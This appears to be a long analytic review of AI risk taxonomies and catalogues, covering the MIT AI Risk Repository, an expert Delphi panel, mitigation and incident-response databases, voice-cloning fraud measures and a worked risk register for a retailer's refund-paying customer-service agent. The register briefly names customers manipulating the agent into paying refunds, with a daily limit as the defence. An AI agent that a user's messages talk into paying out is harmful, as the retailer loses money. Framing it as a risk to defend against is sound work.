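Averages also hide disagreement among experts. A mean of 20% could come from a panel in which everyone answered 20%, or from one in which a fifth of the experts were certain of catastrophe and the rest thought it impossible. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed most over how many points to give the catastrophic level. The experts disagreed more about risks such as misalignment and power centralisation, which have no historical record on which to base estimates. Publishing the median and range alongside each mean would help readers see how far a few very worried experts had raised it.

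### Comparing the panel with forecasters

People find small probabilities hard to estimate. An expert who thinks a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance may still give it one point out of 100, which is ten times their actual estimate. If many experts rounded up like this for all 24 risks, few averages would be close to zero.

Earlier forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 were much lower. In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The participants' estimates, reported in 2023, ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The Delphi study also counts a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, which should produce much higher figures, so the gap does not show that its panel was too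 pessimistic.

The tournament does show that the choice of forecasters affects the estimate. Its AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both groups answered the same question, so different definitions cannot explain the eightfold gap. The results don't show which group was right, because superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest.

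Saeri and colleagues chose AI specialists because they thought general forecasters would lack the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks. They accept that this may have made the probabilities less accurate, but say the results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is weak support, because probabilities ten times lower would also meet that standard. The highest probability in the study would then be about 2% instead of 21.5%, and no risk would reach the 10% threshold.

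### Breaking a risk into steps

Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear power stations, avoids asking for one number that covers everything. Analysts break an accident into a chain of events, estimate how likely each event is if the previous one has happened, and multiply. For the hospital chatbot, the calculation might look like this:

1. Nurses ask 20,000 questions a year about children's doses.
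2. The chatbot gives a wrong dose in one answer out of 500, or 40 times a year.
3. Nurses fail to notice one wrong dose in ten, which leaves four.
4. A quarter of those cause a serious injury, or one a year.

The hospital can measure most of these numbers. If nurses missed half as many errors, it would expect one serious injury every two years instead of one a year. The method also prevents some of the double counting found in catalogues, because it treats the poor data, the wrong dose, the nurse's overreliance and the injury as parts of one accident.

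The result can still be very uncertain. If each of the three rates in the example could be three times too high or too low, the number of injuries could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. An analysis also leaves out any chain of events that nobody thought of, which makes the total too low. For a biological attack, analysts would have little data on most steps and would again have to ask experts, but each expert could judge a step they knew well, such as how often novices succeed at a laboratory procedure.

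Competitive dynamics is harder to include because it could change the probabilities in many chains at once, rather than acting as a single step in one. It could shorten safety testing, weaken security and encourage companies to deploy systems before they are ready. To account for this, analysts could calculate each chain twice, once with strong competition and once without.

### Who is vulnerable and who should act

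Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to score seven types of people and organisations from 1 to 5 on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for dealing with it. Vulnerability combined exposure to AI systems with how badly the group would be harmed. Responsibility combined a duty to act, the ability to act, and a causal role in the harm.

| Group | Typical vulnerability | Typical responsibility |
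|---|---|---|
| Members of the public affected by AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| AI users | 4–5 | At most about 3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Varies by risk | 4–5 |
| Providers of computing power and data | 2 for most risks | Comparatively low |

In the hospital example, the child is an affected member of the public and the nurse is a user. Under the panel's general pattern, both are highly vulnerable, and the developer and the regulator have most of the responsibility. The hospital, which deploys the chatbot, also has a substantial share.

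Saeri and colleagues note that this separation is normal in other industries. Airline passengers are most vulnerable to a crash, but engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing one. The team is concerned that AI lacks the mandatory standards, enforcement and liability rules that make companies in those industries act. A developer that slows down to improve safety bears the loss itself, while most of the benefit goes to others. The team therefore argues that voluntary action is not enough. This argument is plausible, but it is based on economic reasoning about incentives, not on the ratings, which record only whom the experts consider responsible.

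The panel mostly assigned responsibility to organisations that few of its members worked for. Only nine experts worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government. A panel with more developers might have given more responsibility to the businesses that deploy AI.

The experts disagreed partly because a single score combined three meanings of responsibility. One expert rated governments minimally responsible for AI-enabled fraud, comparing them to judges, who hold criminals to account but do not cause crimes. Another argued that the companies replacing workers with chatbots should look after those workers, rather than the chatbots' makers, just as nobody expects makers of solar panels to look after coal miners. Both might agree with their colleagues about who has the power to act but disagree about who has a duty to do so.

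The panel agreed more at the top of the scale than in the middle. It reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. This is partly because consensus was defined as most experts choosing the median score, and when the median is 5, the highest possible score, at least half of them must have chosen it.

Experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy, and considered information, national security and finance the most vulnerable across the risks. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. They rated accommodation, food and other services among the least vulnerable, but that category also includes charities and religious organisations. One expert pointed to a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the data of more than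 515,000 vulnerable people. A charity that relied on the sector's low average could seriously underestimate its own risk.

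## Matching risks to measures that reduce them

The Delphi panel estimated how much a general mitigation effort might reduce each risk, but people who have to act need specific measures. Researchers have collected these from published recommendations and from news reports of what people did after something went wrong.

### Mitigations from published frameworks

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracts 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. It counts as a mitigation anything people do to make a risk less likely or less damaging. Its sources include NIST's profile for generative AI, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

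The project was a rapid scan, not a systematic review. The team started with documents it considered eligible, followed their references and looked for work by prominent authors and organisations. It tried to extract the mitigations with language models, but the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted them. People therefore did the extraction and made the final decision on every classification.

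The team tried grouping the mitigations in several ways, including by the risk each one addresses and by who carries it out. The grouping that fitted the most mitigations combined the stage of a system's life with whether the mitigation acts on the technology or on people. After three rounds of revision, the taxonomy had four categories and 23 subcategories.

| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategory |
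|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Not classified | 16 (2%) | None |

The rarest types of mitigation are conflict-of-interest protections and staged deployment (eight rows each), model alignment (nine) and whistleblower protection (ten). As with risks, the number of rows depends on how finely each document divides a subject. NIST's profile and a UK government paper supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations, or 45%. Whistleblower protection has only ten rows, but seven of the 13 documents recommend it.

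The jingle problem also affects the terms for risk-reducing measures. All 13 documents discuss "risk management", but they disagree about what it includes. Saeri and colleagues found that "red teaming" refers to different actions by different people. They also cite an earlier survey in which 26% of AI experts answered "I don't know" when asked about "enterprise risk management".

The taxonomy's main limitation for matching is that it groups measures by what people do, not by the risk they reduce, so a reader can look up access management but not measures against fraud. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their mitigations to risks, but the paper describes database fields only for an identifier, a name and a description, not for the risk. The public version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, still presents the taxonomy as a draft.

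### Responses from incident reports

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, started from incidents instead. They took 9,705 news records from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. Using the language model GPT-5-mini, they found responses in 6,902 of the records. A formatting error lost nine of these, leaving 6,893 to classify.

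The researchers asked the model to draft categories from batches of responses, then compared the drafts with the MIT taxonomy by hand. They added four categories for responses that did not fit:

| New category | Example | Share of records, by source |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy after a regulator's order | 20–25% |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | A US judge fined two lawyers and their firm for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up | 34–45% |
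| Financial, economic and market controls | Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for a refund policy its chatbot had invented | 13–16% |
| Avoidance and denial | A company insists that it obeyed the law and refuses to remove a system | 3–4% |

They also added two subcategories to the existing categories, one for training and support and one for investigating a particular incident. Investigation was the most common response.

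The legal and financial categories mostly cover outside pressure on companies from courts, regulators and markets, which the MIT taxonomy does not list as separate controls. Corrective and restrictive actions are less new, because companies usually take them themselves and the MIT taxonomy already includes emergency shutdowns and bans on high-stakes uses. Denying a problem does not reduce it, and in a revised version of the paper, Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge this and treat denial as a response but not a mitigation. They also dropped a claim that their additions expanded the taxonomy by 67%. They had calculated that figure by dividing the number of new labels by the number of old ones, so it measured how often the press reports lawsuits and investigations. The taxonomy itself grew by 39%, from 23 subcategories to 32.

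To check the coding, two people independently labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. Each record could have up to five labels, so the researchers compared sets of labels with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = labels in both sets ÷ labels in either set

If one person chooses "investigation" and "reporting" and the other chooses "investigation" and "court action", they share one label out of three, so the index is 0.33. Over the whole sample, the index was 0.66 between the two people, 0.76 between the model and one of them, and 0.81 between the model and the other. The corresponding kappa values, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.76, 0.84 and 0.88.

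These good results show less than they seem to. The model and the annotators received only the names of the 32 subcategories, without the definitions or the rules for borderline cases, so the test shows that they understood the names in similar ways, not that they applied the taxonomy as its makers intended. It also doesn't show whether the model had picked out real responses. In one record, the extracted "mitigations" were an executive thanking a protesting engineer and someone removing the engineer from the hall. Another record consisted largely of a security company's advice to check web addresses before clicking on them.

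The counts also refer to news records rather than separate incidents, so a well-publicised response can count several times. The Air Canada case, for example, appears in all three sources.

### Risks and measures in one catalogue

Gipiškis and colleagues put sources of risk and measures to manage it in the same chapters and label each item as one or the other. This works well for some subjects, such as bias, where the section describes how bias arises and then lists ways to reduce it in the data, during training and after training.

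It works less well for fraud. The section on societal impacts has items on deepfakes and impersonation but no measures. Readers have to look for watermarking under post-deployment practices and for controlled access to models under cybersecurity. Saeri and colleagues count this catalogue among the documents that explicitly link mitigations to risks, which seems to overstate how explicit the links are.

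The catalogue wrongly labels "Release strategy disagreement between developers" as a risk management measure. The text beneath it describes a danger: if one developer releases a capable model without restrictions, criminals can use it and ignore the restricted ones. Software that collected measures by their labels would recommend the disagreement as a safeguard.

### Fraud by voice cloning, step by step

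The MIT team has not yet connected its risks to its mitigations. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website that shows the initiative's risks, incidents and governance documents side by side for each subdomain but leaves readers to connect them. Michaels was still exploring a systematic mapping from risks to mitigations, so for now users have to match them themselves. Voice cloning is an example of what that involves.

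In a typical case, a criminal copies someone's voice and phones a relative to ask for money. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used for Fraudulent Scams* (2024) summarises a warning from the British bank Starling that three seconds of audio from social media are enough to make the copy. US authorities have reported losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Cause Major Financial Losses in the US* (2026).

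A suitable entry from the MIT repository reads "Facilitating fraud, cheating, forgery, and impersonation scams". PromptRiskDB's *Fraud*, a page in an independent copy of the database, shows its causal code as human, intentional and post-deployment. Each part of the code helps to narrow the search:

- **Human.** The cloning tool may be working exactly as its makers intended, so making it more accurate would not help. Measures need to affect what people can do with it, or what happens to them afterwards.
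- **Intentional.** The criminal will try to get around any obstacle. In the hospital example, a label saying "check this dose" might work because the nurse wants to get the dose right. A criminal would remove a label saying "this voice is synthetic" or choose a tool that doesn't add one.
- **Post-deployment.** The fraud happens while people are using the tool, so monitoring and controls on payments are worth considering.

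The code does not specify where in the fraud someone could intervene. That requires breaking the crime into steps:

| Step | Possible measures | Who could apply them |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal finds a recording | Limit who can hear recordings posted online | The speaker, social media companies |
| The criminal clones the voice | Check the customer's identity and the speaker's consent; watch for misuse; watermark the output | Companies that provide cloning tools |
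| The criminal calls the victim | Detect synthetic speech | Telephone companies, bank call centres |
| The victim believes the caller | Agree on a family password; hang up and call back on a known number | Families, with advice from banks and charities |
| The victim sends money | Delay unusual payments and question the customer | Banks |
| The criminal collects the money | Freeze accounts, compensate victims, prosecute | Banks, police, courts |

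This resembles bow-tie analysis, one of the methods that Gipiškis and colleagues describe. An analyst writes the unwanted event in the middle of a page, its causes and the measures that could prevent it on the left, and its effects and the measures that could limit them on the right. If the event is the victim's payment, checks on the cloning tool belong on the left and compensation on the right.

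Several of the most promising measures have little to do with AI. A bank that delays a suspicious payment can stop the fraud whether the caller cloned a voice or imitated it unaided. Such measures are easy to miss in the MIT mitigation database because its sources mostly address organisations that develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their sources cover users, purchasers and affected communities less.

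The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* divides measures against AI-enhanced investment scams into those that protect all investors or a large group of them and those that work at the individual level. For voice cloning, payment delays are a group-level measure and family passwords are an individual one. A family password protects only people who have heard the advice and remember it during a frightening call.

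### Why one risk needs many measures

No single measure covers every voice impersonation scam. The AI Incident Database's *Voice cloning impersonation scammers* includes a Taiwanese case from September 2026 in which prosecutors alleged that a gang used custom voice-changing software to pose as women in calls to men it had met through dating apps. The gang allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. Identity checks by commercial providers would not stop criminals who have their own software, and a family password would not help a victim who has never met the person the caller claims to be. Payment controls and prosecution would still apply.

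A measure can also reduce several risks. Identity checks on customers, for example, could discourage fraud, political disinformation and fake sexual recordings. Because the relationship is many-to-many, a database that lists measures in a "mitigation" column beside each risk would either repeat the same measures hundreds of times or leave most of them out.

The measures also affect one another. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds that would otherwise all succeed. Checks by one provider block 60% of them, but two-thirds of the blocked criminals switch to another tool:

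share stopped = share blocked × share who do not find another tool = 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.20

The checks therefore prevent 200 frauds, not 600. If payment delays stop half of the remaining 800, 400 still succeed. The real number could be higher, because criminals who switch tools may also be better at persuading victims to get past the bank's questions.

Measures that reduce a risk can also block legitimate uses. Someone who has lost their voice, for example, might want it cloned from old recordings. A strict consent check that requires the speaker to read out a statement would block that person as well as criminals.

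### When the causal code misleads

As with biased training data, the best time to act may be well before the harm. The fraud is coded as post-deployment, but a company has to design a consent check before it releases its tool. The fraud is also coded as human-caused because a criminal commits it, but the people best placed to prevent the loss may work at a bank.

The code is also too broad for choosing between measures. PromptRiskDB groups 66 entries under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and about four in five of those it lists are coded as intentional and post-deployment. The subdomain also includes plagiarism in education. Submitting an AI-written essay and cloning a voice to commit fraud could therefore have the same domain and causal codes, but delaying bank transfers could help only with the fraud.

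Automatic matching also has problems. PromptRiskDB links risks to attack methods and then attaches the defences associated with those methods. For the impersonation entry, this produces deepfake detection, user training and "multi-modal sensors". The sensors could make sense for a system that checks both a face and a voice, but not for a person answering the telephone. A similar entry on fraud and scams with language models has the same causal code but no suggested measures. Nobody has linked it to an attack method, so the empty field doesn't mean that the risk can't be reduced.

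### Recommended, used and effective

Evidence that experts recommend a measure doesn't show that anyone uses it, and neither recommendation nor use shows that it reduces harm. Voice-cloning safeguards illustrate the difference. The MIT mitigation taxonomy gives identity checks and restrictions on creating deepfakes as examples, so both have been recommended in published work. Many voice-cloning products have safeguards, but Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports an assessment that found them easy to sidestep in many cases. Even a safeguard that nobody could sidestep might not reduce fraud if criminals moved to another product.

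The MIT mitigation database mainly shows which measures have been recommended. Saeri and colleagues did not evaluate effectiveness, cost or how measures interact, and they caution that the number of times a measure appears may not reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it. For example, the database counts ten mitigations from the vetoed Californian bill, although the bill never obliged anyone to carry them out. In its guidance for AI assistants, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asks them to "clearly separate mitigation actions from evidence about their effectiveness".

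The incident study comes closer to showing what people do, but journalists often report promises in the same language as completed actions, and the researchers labelled both. For instance, after a 16-year-old's death, OpenAI said it was working on stronger protections for teenagers. Popchanovska and colleagues state that such a report does not establish that the company carried out the response or that it reduced harm. The study probably also underestimates technical repairs, which companies make privately, and overestimates lawsuits, which are public.

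Gipiškis and colleagues come closest to grading the evidence for measures. They mark some "Experimental", meaning that studies often show an effect but knowledge of the drawbacks is immature, or that the method is still at the research stage. Measures without the mark are not necessarily proven to work. Watermarking is unmarked, for example, although they say only that a watermark should "ideally" survive attempts to degrade it. They also deliberately leave out advice on when to use each measure.

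Better evidence must come from outside these databases. A bank could randomly apply a payment delay to half of its unusual transfers, then compare how much money customers lost to fraud in each group. It would also need to count the legitimate payments it delayed. A provider of voice-cloning tools could hire testers to try to copy voices without permission, but that would measure only how well its own checks work, not how many criminals switch to other tools.

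Popchanovska and colleagues propose linking responses to later outcomes, such as whether similar incidents recur and how long recovery takes. This would be an improvement, but simple comparisons could mislead. Companies and courts probably respond most strongly to the worst incidents, so strong responses could appear alongside bad outcomes even if the responses helped. Researchers would need to compare incidents that were equally serious at the start and obtain follow-up information that a single news article rarely contains.

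## Using a shared catalogue, and whether it improves risk management

Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design. Radical Compliance's *Repository of AI Risks Available*, a commentary for compliance officers, suggests that internal auditors first ask the rest of the company where it might use AI, then look for matching risks in the repository. Turning the repository's 1,725 rows into a list that a manager can use takes several more steps.

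### From 1,725 entries to seven risks

Suppose an online retailer plans to let an AI agent answer customers' messages. The agent can look up orders and pay refunds of up to $100 without human approval. The retailer buys the model from a developer and connects it to a 15-year-old order system.

The team reads the subdomain definitions and keeps ten: the three on discrimination and toxicity, the two on privacy and security, the two on human-computer interaction, false information, fraud, and lack of robustness. These hold about 750 rows, roughly half of the coded entries, so filtering alone does not produce a usable list. Filtering can also remove relevant risks, and the team restores two subdomains that it first dropped. It restores job quality, which it had considered a matter for governments, because the system could affect the 40 people who answer the messages now. It also restores multi-agent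 risks, which had seemed remote, because some customers may send their own AI agents to ask for refunds.

Subdomain names can mislead. A team worried about customers who trick the agent into paying refunds might search for "fraud", but that subdomain covers people who use AI to cheat others. Saeri and colleagues describe a similar case, in which fraudsters exploit the software a retailer uses to check photographs of returned goods. They class it as a security vulnerability.

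The next step is to remove duplicates, as Rao and colleagues did with the risks they extracted from model cards. Their software treated two descriptions as duplicates if they scored at least 75 out of 100 for similarity of wording and above 0.85 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, and it kept the longer one. This caught only some of the duplicates, so one researcher read through each category and removed the rest, and a second checked the removals.

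The retailer would probably need to do more of this by hand. In the model cards, 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of one another, whereas the repository contains different wordings of the same problem. "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" and IBM's "revealing personal information in output" have few words in common, so they could easily fail the wording test.

The team then adds risks that the catalogue lacks or mentions only in general terms. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that the repository has no main domain for identity governance, the control of the accounts and permissions that software uses. For the retailer, one such risk is an agent that still has access to payment records months after a trial ended. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) offers a more specialised list for AI agents at work, with 44 subcategories. To build it, the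 researchers sorted 8,356 generated scenarios, 222 workplace incidents and 11 agent failures into an existing taxonomy and added categories for those that did not fit.

The finished register might look like this:

| Risk | Starting point | What the retailer added | First measure and owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a refund policy that the company has to honour | False information | Refund rules differ by country | Quote the written policy; customer service |
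| The agent shows one customer another's address | Privacy | The agent can open every order | Limit access to the verified customer's orders; IT |
| A customer manipulates the agent into paying refunds | Security vulnerabilities | The $100 limit applies per refund, not per customer | Set a daily limit per customer; finance |
| Customers who write in Spanish get worse answers | Unequal performance | One customer in five writes in Spanish | Compare results by language; customer service |
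| A customer follows bad advice about a smoking heater | Overreliance and unsafe use | The company sells electric heaters | Pass safety messages to a person; product safety |
| The agent pays the same refund twice | Lack of robustness | The old order system often times out | Check for an earlier payment; IT |
| Nobody can take over when the agent fails | Local, with help from the workplace list | Most experienced staff will move to other jobs | Keep a trained group and hold drills; operations |

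The catalogue supplied most of the subjects, and it may have been the only reason the team thought about Spanish speakers. Every fact in the third column came from people who knew the business. The team also had to decide which risks to put first and which measures to use.

Software can help with the first pass. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from IBM. The user describes a planned system and chooses one of nine taxonomies, including MIT's, and a language model proposes a list of risks for the user to review. For a medical chatbot that assesses symptoms, it proposes risks including "Data Privacy" and "Confabulation", and the user can open each one to see similar risks in other taxonomies, possible controls and relevant benchmarks. This would save the retailer some reading, but the model works only from the description. If the description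 doesn't mention that the order system times out, the list is unlikely to include double refunds.

### The AI Risk Navigator

The MIT AI Risk Initiative originally published its risks, incidents and governance documents as separate databases at separate addresses. Spencer Michaels found them awkward to use and built the AI Risk Navigator to connect them through the Domain Taxonomy. Michaels released the first version in April 2026. The retailer could open the page on false information and find published risks, reported incidents and governance documents on that subject. It could also search everything at once for "chatbot", or filter the incidents by date.

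Michaels and colleagues point out that each incident is listed under only one domain, even if it involves several. A chatbot that gave a customer false information and leaked their address would therefore appear on only one of the two relevant pages. In its guidance for AI assistants, the MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the Navigator a research prototype and warns against presenting its datasets as legal or safety advice. The retailer can use the Navigator to find examples, but should read the original law or report before relying on what it finds.

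### What companies do with the risks on the list

A shared set of categories lets researchers compare different kinds of evidence. Saeri and colleagues compared the risks that 200 large companies publicly acknowledge with the ratings from the Delphi panel of experts. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the panel considered most severe (correlation −0.16, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.28).

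Companies seemed to pay some attention to their own exposure. Among the 100 largest, the percentage that acknowledged a risk was higher by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point of vulnerability on the panel's five-point scale. But even when the panel rated a company's sector as extremely vulnerable to a risk, the company failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time. Companies in the group that includes retailers, transport companies and utilities acknowledged an average of 2.6 risks among the 100 largest companies, and an estimated 0.5 among the largest 1,000.

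Some of these omissions are less worrying than they look. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged power centralisation, but a supermarket, for example, has little reason to discuss who controls advanced AI. The omission is more striking for the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100.

The study provides little evidence of how well companies manage risks. Of the 100 largest, 71 reported some kind of mitigation, but they linked mitigations to risks so rarely that the team dropped its plan to match the two. The team also asked 178 companies for corrections and missing documents, and 16 responded. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a presentation for NIST, Thompson proposes surveying companies about what they do in private, which would be better evidence.

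Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on AI risks in a standard form. Every large company would cover a small set of common risks, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, then add those its sector is vulnerable to and those that come with its role as a developer or deployer. They point to climate reporting in the United Kingdom, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government required them to publish the figures. This result is encouraging, but unlike a voluntary statement about AI risks, the British rule was compulsory and concerned a quantity that companies can measure.

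### Evidence of use and evidence of benefit

Researchers and toolmakers are the best-documented users of the repository. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes the MIT categories alongside CSET's taxonomy of harms and the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy. *RiskNet* (2026) applies the MIT categories to a large collection of news reports. The mapping of AGORA's laws and the Delphi study also use them, although the MIT team led or helped run both.

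Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, used the repository as a starting point for its own list of risks, according to a testimonial from its head of AI published by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Auditors at Eticas have matched their taxonomy to MIT's. There is less evidence that regulators have used the repository. The initiative reports talks at NIST and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but gives no example of a rule or inspection that changed as a result. It also reports more than 360 citations and 370,000 website users, which shows that many people have found the repository but not whether it helped them.

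No published study appears to have tested whether people who use the repository identify or manage risks better than people who do not. The closest evidence comes from tools that help designers think of possible harms.

*Farsight* (2024) compares two versions of such a tool with a written guide. People listed many more harms with the tool. The effect sizes were 1.57 and 1.48, so the averages differed by about one and a half times the typical spread of the results. However, the count included harms that the AI generated and participants only selected, so a tool that offers suggestions was almost bound to produce longer lists. On average, the harms listed with the tool were no more likely or severe.

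In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tested a tool that searches 2,034 past incidents for those most relevant to a new product. The 21 participants' diagrams and spoken accounts suggested that they considered a broader range of risks and used incidents to justify their judgements. They also missed some information, so the researchers added 13 features, including vulnerable groups, legal jurisdiction and existing safeguards. These are much like the local facts that the retailer had to supply.

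Tang and colleagues report that the original tool's recommendations beat a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons, and the expanded tool's recommendations did so in 91.4%. A language model judged these comparisons, using criteria drawn from the same user study when it judged the expanded tool. The results show that the recommendations matched what participants had asked for, but not whether they helped anyone prevent a failure.

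Both studies may also make the tools look better than they are because of who takes part. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that developers who already care about responsible AI (RAI) are more likely to volunteer for such studies.

### The case against another common list

Slattery and colleagues hoped to reduce the duplication of taxonomies, but they also created two new ones. Previtali and Furtado, in *Naming the unseen*, write that the abundance of frameworks can leave professionals "more confused than confident", and welcome the repository because it organises existing work. Others have responded to it with more taxonomies. Gipiškis and colleagues objected that some categories in the Domain Taxonomy are causes, then proposed one taxonomy of harms and another of risk sources. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain about the number of taxonomies but also present their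 own.

A merged list can also be harder to use than the lists it combines. Credo AI found this with an earlier library of risks compiled from several sources, which had duplicates, mixed broad risks with narrow ones and was unnecessarily large. The company replaced it with 50 scenarios in 15 groups, and 42 controls that together address every scenario. This is the company's account of its own product, but the retailer had the same problems with its 750 rows.

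Box-ticking is a more serious concern. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. A company could write one reassuring sentence for each and change nothing. Saeri and colleagues found a similar weakness in the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting framework. A company could complete the framework's form without naming any risk it faces. On a better form, companies would have to state the risk, the measure against it and proof that the measure works. The retailer, for example, would have to show the results of its Spanish tests.

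Settling on categories too soon is another danger. The MIT team and its partners have applied the same 24 subdomains to published frameworks, incidents, laws, company documents and expert opinion, so a risk without a subdomain, such as harm to animals, can be missed in all five.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) is a useful check on the MIT catalogue because its own categories come from Reddit posts. It marks each MIT subdomain as covered, partly covered or not covered by those categories. AI welfare was not covered, and competitive dynamics matched only a category about misleading claims by AI vendors. The paper counts "slop", the flood of unlabelled AI content, towards MIT's subdomain on pollution of the information ecosystem. But MIT's definition concerns personalised misinformation that traps people in filter bubbles, and slop doesn't have to be personalised or false. Anyone who read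 only the label "covered" would miss what Reddit users had added.

### Mappings, versions and rules against duplicates

Supporters of shared catalogues reply that people can keep several taxonomies if they record how the categories correspond. IBM's tool does this for nine taxonomies, and companies can add their own taxonomies. Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate matches to binding laws and auditable standards from matches to voluntary guidance and research, so an auditor can see whether a match has any legal weight. But auditors have to review the matches by hand whenever an outside framework changes.

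Version control is a simpler remedy, and the MIT taxonomy needs it. The AI Incident Database still describes 23 subdomains, the number before the team added multi-agent risks. *RiskNet* gives 25 and credits the MIT Media Lab, although the repository comes from MIT FutureTech. *RiskNet* also uses only eight causal types, which implies two answers to each causal question and no "Other". Combining these sources without checking for such differences would mix different classifications under one name.

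Eticas has a good system for avoiding this. Each category has a permanent web address, and each audit records which version of the taxonomy it used. When the company renamed "PII leakage" (PII is personally identifiable information) and broadened it to cover other sensitive information, it redirected the old address to the new category. An old audit therefore remains readable, though it isn't equivalent to a new one because its test was narrower.

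The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) requires that a new taxonomy not substantially duplicate an existing one. It also calls for unique identifiers and a reasonable number of categories, and gives preference to authors who will keep applying the taxonomy to new incidents. These rules can keep one database tidy, but researchers can still publish other taxonomies elsewhere. Journals could ask authors to map their taxonomy to an existing one and explain what the new one makes possible.

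### Why one taxonomy is not enough

Some new taxonomies would pass that test easily, because people need to group risks for different reasons. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) sorts earlier taxonomies by purpose and audience, and finds that some are meant for the public, some for AI researchers and others for particular industries such as finance and health. A bank monitoring its models statistically and a campaigner explaining harms to the public would get little use from each other's list.

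Galdon Clavell and colleagues have an unusually clear rule for dividing their taxonomy into categories. They split a category if auditors would need two methods to test it, and merge two categories if auditors would always test them together. They considered the MIT repository's entries too numerous for planning an audit. Their own taxonomy has 70 subcategories, and a typical audit uses between 10 and 30 of them. The rule suits auditors, but it would be a poor way to organise the effects of AI on employment, which no single test can measure.

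The strongest case is for short working lists drawn from a large catalogue and linked back to it. The retailer's register has seven risks, each with a named owner, which makes it far more practical than the repository. When the retailer buys a second AI system, the team can use the links to return to the subdomains it set aside instead of starting over.

### A study that could settle the question

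Researchers could run a randomised trial to test whether a shared catalogue improves risk management. They would recruit large companies that are introducing customer-service agents and enrol every team, not just the enthusiastic ones. They would randomly assign each team to use its normal method, a short list of risks written for customer-service agents, or the MIT repository and Navigator. All teams would have the same number of hours to assess their risks. Including the short list would help show whether any benefit came from the repository itself or from having any list at all.

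The teams would first assess the same practice system, in which the researchers had planted faults such as a refund that the agent pays twice. The faults should come from the records of real customer-service agents, since faults chosen from the MIT subdomains would favour the repository. Suppose teams find half the faults on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the researchers want to detect an improvement of ten points. A common rule of thumb, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, is:

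teams per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² = 16 × (20 ÷ 10)² = 64

That makes 192 teams in all, which is a lot, but customer-service agents are common enough for it to be possible.

The researchers would then follow the companies' real agents for a year. Independent reviewers would read a random sample of each agent's conversations, without knowing which method its team had used, and count the serious errors. The companies' own incident counts could mislead, because a team that knows about more risks may notice and report more incidents. The reviewers would also check whether the measures in each register were in place.

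If teams with the repository wrote longer registers but their agents made just as many serious errors, the repository would have added only paperwork. If the short list worked as well as the repository, most companies should use short lists, and the repository would be more useful to the people who write those lists than to the companies that use them.
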